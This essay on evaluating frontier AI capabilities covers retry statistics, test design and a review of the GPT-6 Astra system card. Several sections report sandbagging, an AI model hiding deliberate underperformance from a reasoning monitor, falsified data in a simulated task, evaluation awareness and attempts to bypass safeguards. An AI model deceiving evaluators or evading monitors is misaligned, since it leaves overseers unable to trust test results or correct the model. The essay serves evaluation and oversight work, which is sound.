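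Raising the token budget quickly becomes expensive, because each doubling adds only about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In an example from AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. At the same gain per doubling, it would need about 2.4 billion tokens to reach 60%. A run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so one with 2.4 billion might cost nearly $500. An evaluator running each of 71 tasks five times would pay around $170,000, while a criminal with one target would pay for only one run at a time.

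### Many attempts and a perfect judge

A user can also spend the money on many separate attempts and keep the best. To estimate how much this could add, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, ran 21 models ten times on each question in 16 benchmarks, from coding to medicine. An ideal router, which always sends a question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, would make 54% fewer errors than the best single model on each benchmark.

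They then let every model answer every question and assumed a perfect judge who picks a right answer whenever there is one. That removed 66% of the errors with one answer per model and 82% with ten. The paper's subtitle claims that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance, which is misleading, because average accuracy rose only from 82.4% to 95.2%. Fowler and colleagues also describe the comparison as one at matched cost, but their own table for the 82% result puts the average cost at $9.34, compared with $0.17 for the best single model. (Most of the authors work at Martian, a company that develops software for routing questions between models.)

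Much of the gain comes from the judge. GPQA Diamond, one of the 16 benchmarks, has science questions with four possible answers each. If 21 models all guessed at random, at least one would be right 99.8% of the time, and a perfect judge would pick the correct answer. The models would get a near-perfect score only because the judge knew the answers.

Now suppose a model writes a working program in 5% of its attempts and makes 50 attempts. The chance that at least one program works is

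1 − (1 − 0.05)^50 ≈ 92%

but on average 47 or 48 of the 50 programs don't work, and the user has to find one that does.

| How the user chooses | Chance of ending up with a working program |
|---|---|
| At random | 5% |
| With a check that passes 90% of working programs and 10% of the others, then at random | 32% |
| With a perfect check | 92% |

Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a way of checking answers that costs nothing and never errs. Someone attacking a computer nearly has this, because he can see whether he got in, but a person seeking legal advice may not learn which of 50 answers was right until she has lost in court.

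### What ten runs can show

Evaluators often run a long test ten times. If a model fails all ten, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, since a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. If it succeeds three times, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, an evaluator who runs it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no successes, but an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one. To rule out a success rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the evaluator would need 299 runs without a success. At $10 a run, this is affordable for one task. A trial that needs a new novice for each attempt would require 299 novices, nearly twice as many people as in Hong's whole study.

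An attacker, a customer and a regulator need different figures from the same test.

| Who is asking | Figure that matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker who can retry | Chance of at least one success in all his attempts | 5% per attempt gives 92% over 50 attempts |
| A customer who relies on every result | Chance that all the results are right | 95% per task gives 8% over 50 tasks |
| A regulator deciding whether a model is safe | Highest success rate that the test has not ruled out | No success in 10 runs leaves up to 26% |

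The attacker also cares about the cost per success. AISI takes this measure from the security firm Irregular and defines it as the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $10 a run and a 5% success rate, a success costs $200. The regulator should combine her figure with the attacker's, because a success rate that looks harmless for one attempt may not be harmless over 50.

The 92% is too high if attempts on the same target tend to fail together. Suppose the model can never break into half of all targets and has a 10% chance per attempt against the rest. Its average success rate per attempt is still 5%, but an attacker who tries one target 50 times succeeds only about half the time. An evaluator can see this by reporting results for each task separately.

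### When a model recognises the test

All these calculations assume the model performs as well as it can. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might sandbag, deliberately doing worse than it can. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet (released in early 2025) was current, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that models showed only a basic ability to manipulate test results, and only when told to. It did not yet consider unprompted sandbagging a significant risk. Redwood Research thought the models available when it wrote could not sandbag selectively on the most important tests.

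Those judgements are old, and models have since become far more capable. In 2026 Ziosi and colleagues listed as an open problem that capable systems might undermine their own assessments, and GPT-6 Astra may have noticed that its supply-chain test was a simulation. Neither shows how often frontier models fail tests on purpose.

Even a small chance that a model fails tests on purpose weakens a finding that it lacks an ability. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and that her test would reveal it nine times in ten if the model tried. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability falls to about 9%. If a model with the ability would also fail on purpose one time in ten, the chance falls only to about 16%. More runs make the test less likely to miss the ability by accident, but they can't bring the chance below about 9%, because a model that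 fails on purpose can fail every run.

She therefore needs separate evidence that the model was trying. Redwood Research suggests looking for a score that falls below the trend from earlier models, or for failures on easy tasks by a model that passes harder ones. Training the model on similar tasks can also bring out a hidden ability, provided that the model holds back during training too and is penalised for it. METR suggests checking the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the testers can't recover an ability they know is there, they have little reason to trust their finding that another model lacks one.

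### Realistic tests and safe ones

After the incidents of 2026, AISI tightened its control of internet access, which made its cyber tests safer but less realistic. METR's 2024 guidelines had said that evaluators should repair spurious failures, including those caused by an isolated environment that is accidentally too strict. An evaluator can't repair a deliberate restriction, so she has to allow for it in her margin.

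An agent without the internet can't download attack tools or look up a flaw published last week. It can't rent a server, write to an employee who might give away a password, or ask another model for help. If it fails a test, that may be because it couldn't look up a manual.

Evaluators can safely restore some of what the model loses without internet access. They can copy code libraries and manuals into the test environment, although the copy goes out of date and contains no people to deceive. They can also build a simulated internet, as AISI did for its supply-chain test, but a simulation gives the model more signs that it is being tested. To estimate how much the restrictions lower the model's performance, an evaluator could run it on harmless tasks, such as repairing old programs, with and without internet access. If it succeeded 60% of the time with access and 45% without, the closed test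 probably understates its ability. The gap would be only a rough guide to how much, since an attack may depend on the internet more than a repair does.

A test can also be too easy in other ways. Hong's trial, for example, gave novices a laboratory and materials. Blocking internet access doesn't offset that, because the two errors affect different parts of the work.

If a test needs the live internet, someone has to watch the agent and be able to stop it. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of about 15 hours to get through Zero Energy, so ten runs of that length would need roughly 150 hours of supervision. An evaluator who can supervise only three runs gets a more realistic test but a much less certain result, since three failures would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to 63%.

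## Judging a finished identification: the case of GPT-6 Astra

When a developer has finished its tests, somebody else has to decide whether its conclusions follow from them. That reviewer may work for a regulator, a customer or the developer's own board, and she often has only the published documents to go on. She can ask six questions:

1. Does the developer state each capability so that a test could refute it?
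2. Does it answer all five questions about the model, or only some?
3. Were the tests strong enough to support the conclusions?
4. Who outside the company checked them, and with what access?
5. What does the developer withhold, and why?
6. What new evidence would reopen the findings?

GPT-6 Astra is a good case to test them on because it was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, and the company published its reasoning in stages.

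### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and expert opinion. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, still described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold. It used the same definition of Critical in both announcements, so only the evidence had changed.

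The "cannot rule out" announcement describes the state of the testing, and it can be true of a harmless model if the tests are too weak to clear it. The September announcement instead describes the model itself, so someone could refute it by showing that Astra fails against well-protected systems.

OpenAI acted without waiting for the stronger claim. In August it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It also held back some large training runs for future versions of Astra. It restarted the largest on 28 August, four days before it told the public that Astra was Critical.

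Outsiders had much less time. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that on 1 September OpenAI would not say when the broadly available version would come out. OpenAI began the release two days later and published the system card the same day, so nobody who relied on the card could examine the evidence beforehand.

### What the designation rests on

The strongest evidence comes from OpenAI's own experts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that they had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system in a laboratory. Astra had the source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents. The experts supervised it for safety and checked its results but could not suggest ideas or steer the search.

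After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the version people use. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra got from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours. In its announcement of 1 September, OpenAI wrote that Astra had combined several flaws to do this, but the system card attributes the finished attack to one flaw, and an outsider can't tell which is right.

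A reviewer can turn the browser result into a fairly complete capability statement. With the source code and those tools, Astra can build a working attack on the current version of a major browser in about 41 hours, without technical advice from a person. The statement has no success rate, because OpenAI doesn't report the number of attempts. It also lacks a cost and a baseline, such as the time a skilled human team would need.

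The benchmark results need more caution. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects that some of the flaws appeared in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In another new test, Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets and Sol into one.

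The system card includes cyber capability tests by one outside evaluator, Irregular. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of its successes involved previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This complicates the designation, because OpenAI had rated the previous generation below Critical for much the same reason, reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves in tests.

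The designation therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's tests of two products. OpenAI's results may differ from Irregular's because Irregular tested without public internet access, while OpenAI gave Astra the web and a team of subagents. The two may also mean different things by "hardened". The product names would help settle that, but OpenAI withholds them.

The published evidence better supports a claim about a few well-protected systems than one about "many", the word in OpenAI's definition. OpenAI was still right to apply the stricter safeguards, since an attack on one major browser can reach everyone who uses it. The AI Security Institute later found that Astra took over the Zero Energy network in every completed run, which also supports the decision, although nobody was responding to alerts on that network.

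### Which of the five questions have answers

OpenAI's assessment of Astra's dangerous capabilities covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The rest of the card deals mostly with the model's behaviour and safeguards. Together they answer some of the five questions better than others.

| Question | What the system card covers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
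| What can the model cause? | Three cyber scenarios (a self-spreading attack, disruption of industrial controls, a major intrusion into the financial system) and tests of biological knowledge | Results for each scenario, and a new trial of people with and without Astra |
| Which work cycles does it shorten? | Astra found the cause of about 32 of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research | Time saved over a whole research cycle |
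| Which infrastructure does it expose? | A browser, an operating system, phones and cloud databases | Product names, and how long owners need for repairs |
| Which human roles can it fill? | How often it causes damage during office work | Whether it can do a whole job, and how much checking it needs |
| Which hidden facts can it reveal? | Unknown software flaws | Identifying anonymous writers and locating photographs |

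The card doesn't discuss jobs, which is understandable in a safety document, but it contains one result that an employer could use. OpenAI gave Astra deliberately tricky office tasks and told it to ask before doing anything consequential. Astra caused unintended outcomes in 3.0% of these tests, compared with 8.0% for Sol, and its rate of unauthorised transactions was 4.3%. Ordinary invoices contain fewer traps, so the rate at work should be lower. But a company would want to measure that rate before letting Astra pay suppliers without a clerk.

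The card does not show whether Astra can unmask an anonymous nurse. OpenAI may have tested this elsewhere, but its framework gives it no reason to. A reviewer should record the question as unanswered rather than treat the missing result as a sign that the model is safe.

### What outsiders could check

Apollo Research tested Astra for strategic deception for three days and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. However, in 50.6% of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning effort, Astra mentioned that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

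AISI looked at whether people could monitor Astra by reading its reasoning. It estimated that without written reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. A model that needs fewer written steps gives a monitor less to read. But AISI had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra on longer tasks with tools, so it made no claim about how well monitoring works overall.

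SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, had access to versions of Astra with and without safeguards. Astra got its highest score so far on a test of virology troubleshooting, at 57.8%, but did slightly worse than Sol on two other tests of biological knowledge. A reviewer who saw only the first result would think the improvement was broader than it was.

These evaluators had better access than the public, and OpenAI published unflattering findings about its model. But OpenAI also chose the evaluators, their access and, in effect, their deadline. Six days after the release, it revised the card's alignment section to emphasise that the model is not shown to be reliable just because no failures were observed. The correction was useful, but it came after customers could already use the model.

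### What a finding of "not reached" needs

A model can't fake a working attack, so the Critical rating would stand even if Astra hadn't tried its hardest. A finding that a model falls short of a threshold is less certain, because the model could have done better if it had tried harder. OpenAI made two such findings about Astra, concluding that it had not reached Critical in biology or High in AI self-improvement.

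For the lower biology threshold, High, OpenAI made a cautious assumption. Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, well below the experts' 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI treats Astra as High.

To assess the Critical level, which concerns helping experts develop new biological threats, OpenAI used four tests in which the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. It also ran a version of the model that rarely refuses requests.

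| What the model had to predict | Astra's best score | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a gene-therapy virus assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronavirus proteins allow entry into which animals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus of bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

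Astra missed all four thresholds, three of them by a wide margin. OpenAI set the thresholds with outside experts and calls them preliminary. It describes the tests as stand-ins for dangerous work, so a low score is reassuring only if a model that could do the dangerous work would also do well on these predictions. That is uncertain, because an expert might make the predictions with specialised software and use Astra to plan the project or solve problems in the laboratory. The four tests cover only design, but OpenAI's list of bottlenecks also includes creative ideas, laboratory help, practical organisation and automation.

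One of the tests OpenAI is retiring shows why low scores need an explanation. The model had to find the one protein in a group of five that binds to a target, without knowing that there was only one. Astra scored 0.0%, while Sol had scored 7.6%, and picking one protein at random would be right 20% of the time. OpenAI found that some earlier versions of Astra had learned the number of correct answers from the name of a variable. This would tend to raise the score, so it doesn't explain the zero.

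Astra might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI told it to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor detected fewer than 11% of the questions that Astra deliberately failed, compared with nearly all of Sol's. On programming tasks, it detected none. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't detect covert underperformance reliably. These tests don't show that Astra underperforms without being told to, but if the monitor flags nothing, that is now weak support for a finding that Astra lacks an ability.

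CB-2 is Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. To conclude that a model such as Claude Opus 5.5 has not reached it, Anthropic would need to show that a team with the model still does worse than a team with a leading specialist. Prediction tests like OpenAI's can't show that, because they leave out the team. A small trial might not show it either. Suppose ten teams with a specialist and ten with the model attempt a harmless stand-in project, and six of the specialist teams succeed but only three of the model teams do. If the two kinds of team were equally good, a gap at least that large would still appear more than a third of the time. Anthropic would also need evidence that the model didn't deliberately underperform, and a reason to think that the stand-in project includes the steps a team needs the specialist for.

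A careful developer also states in advance what would change its mind. OpenAI does this for the High rating in biology, which it expects laboratory trials with people might overturn. It is less specific about what would reopen the two findings of "not reached". New affordances should be one reason to reopen them. On 29 September, less than four weeks after the release, OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works for weeks may do things that the same model could not do in a short test.

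### One rating, different access

On 26 October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduced GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI also rates Critical for cybersecurity. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI nevertheless released the model to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, and to developers through its API, with the protections it had built for Astra.

Ten days later, OpenAI announced a third Critical model and restricted it to selected customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model for finding and repairing software flaws. According to ANI's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), the model developed working exploits for 948 of 1,724 flaws in Linux. It also found two previously unknown flaws in engineering software in a mock power plant.

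Terra and GPT-6 Cyber have the same rating because the Critical rating describes what a model can do with suitable tools. The developer decides what each customer may do with the model. OpenAI's rules require safeguards for a Critical model but allow its release once the company considers the safeguards sufficient.

Astra comes with different levels of access. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra refused every task on a benchmark of remote attacks, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of them. A reviewer who read Astra's score of zero as a lack of ability would badly underestimate the model.

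A decision about access therefore needs separate evidence of how well the safeguards work. Four private firms tried to bypass Astra's safeguards and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. But OpenAI's own automated searches found new methods of getting help with attacks, and the company made changes to block them. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards may stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

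Price matters as well. Terra costs a tenth as much per token as Astra, so the same budget buys ten times as many attempts to get past the safeguards. If one attempt in 200 succeeds, someone who can afford 20 attempts with Astra has about a 10% chance of at least one success. With Terra, he can afford 200 attempts and has about a 63% chance, though OpenAI may close his account before he makes 200 attempts. Safeguards that are adequate for an expensive model may therefore be inadequate for a cheaper one with the same rating.

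### Who can demand the evidence

In Europe, developers of the most advanced models have to assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they sign the EU's Code of Practice. CSET explains that companies that sign are presumed to comply with the law. In return, they must write a report on each model that justifies its release. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the underlying rules since August 2026. The public sees far less than the regulator, because a company has to publish a summary only if its model could pose more risk than others already on the European market, and then only as far as necessary to assess or reduce that risk. A model with a new level of cyber ability seems likely to require a summary.

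California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish documents about thresholds. A reviewer can use these documents to check whether a company followed its own rules, but not to determine whether a particular test was good enough.

The US federal government relies on developers' cooperation. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a framework for testing whether models can carry out cyber attacks. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that officials finished the framework by the deadline and that developers can choose whether to take part. The tests are classified. If a model reaches a secret threshold, the government asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before any "trusted partners" get the model.

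Under this order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can then catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, and that the standards agency NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The research centres don't depend on developers for money, and they already have secure buildings and suitable staff. But they work closely with the agencies whose judgement they would be checking, so they would be more independent of the AI companies than of the government.

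The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that CAISSI, the American centre for testing AI, had stopped publishing its findings and had no permanent leader. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

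AISI also depends on companies for access, but it has continued to publish. It released its own results on Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks in September and on Zero Energy in December. A reviewer could compare these results with OpenAI's account, which she can't do when a test is classified.

### How much to keep secret

Some secrecy is clearly justified. OpenAI reported the browser and operating-system flaws to the people who maintain those products, and it withholds the names because many machines may not be patched yet. It also keeps its detailed biological scenarios private, since describing a plausible attack could help someone attempt it. Secret tests also stay useful longer, because developers can't accidentally train a model on questions they have never seen. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is hard to interpret because developers may have accidentally trained it on the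 test's questions.

Companies also have trade secrets to protect. The 41 bugs in OpenAI's debugging test came from its own research experiments, and publishing them could reveal to competitors what the company is working on.

But secrecy can hide weak evidence as well as dangerous details. Outsiders can see that Astra's zero on the protein test needs an explanation only because OpenAI published how the test worked. Secrecy also leaves the owners of exposed systems guessing how urgently they should act. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that decisions with such consequences for the public should be explained publicly.

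Much of what a reviewer needs would be of little use to an attacker. OpenAI could publish how many attempts Astra made on the browser, what they cost, and whether GPT-5.6 Sol failed at the same task, without naming the browser. It could show the confidential details to an assessor with the right clearance, as it already has with its biological scenarios, which it shared with selected outsiders. Once users have the repair, OpenAI could also name the browser and let other researchers judge how well protected it was.
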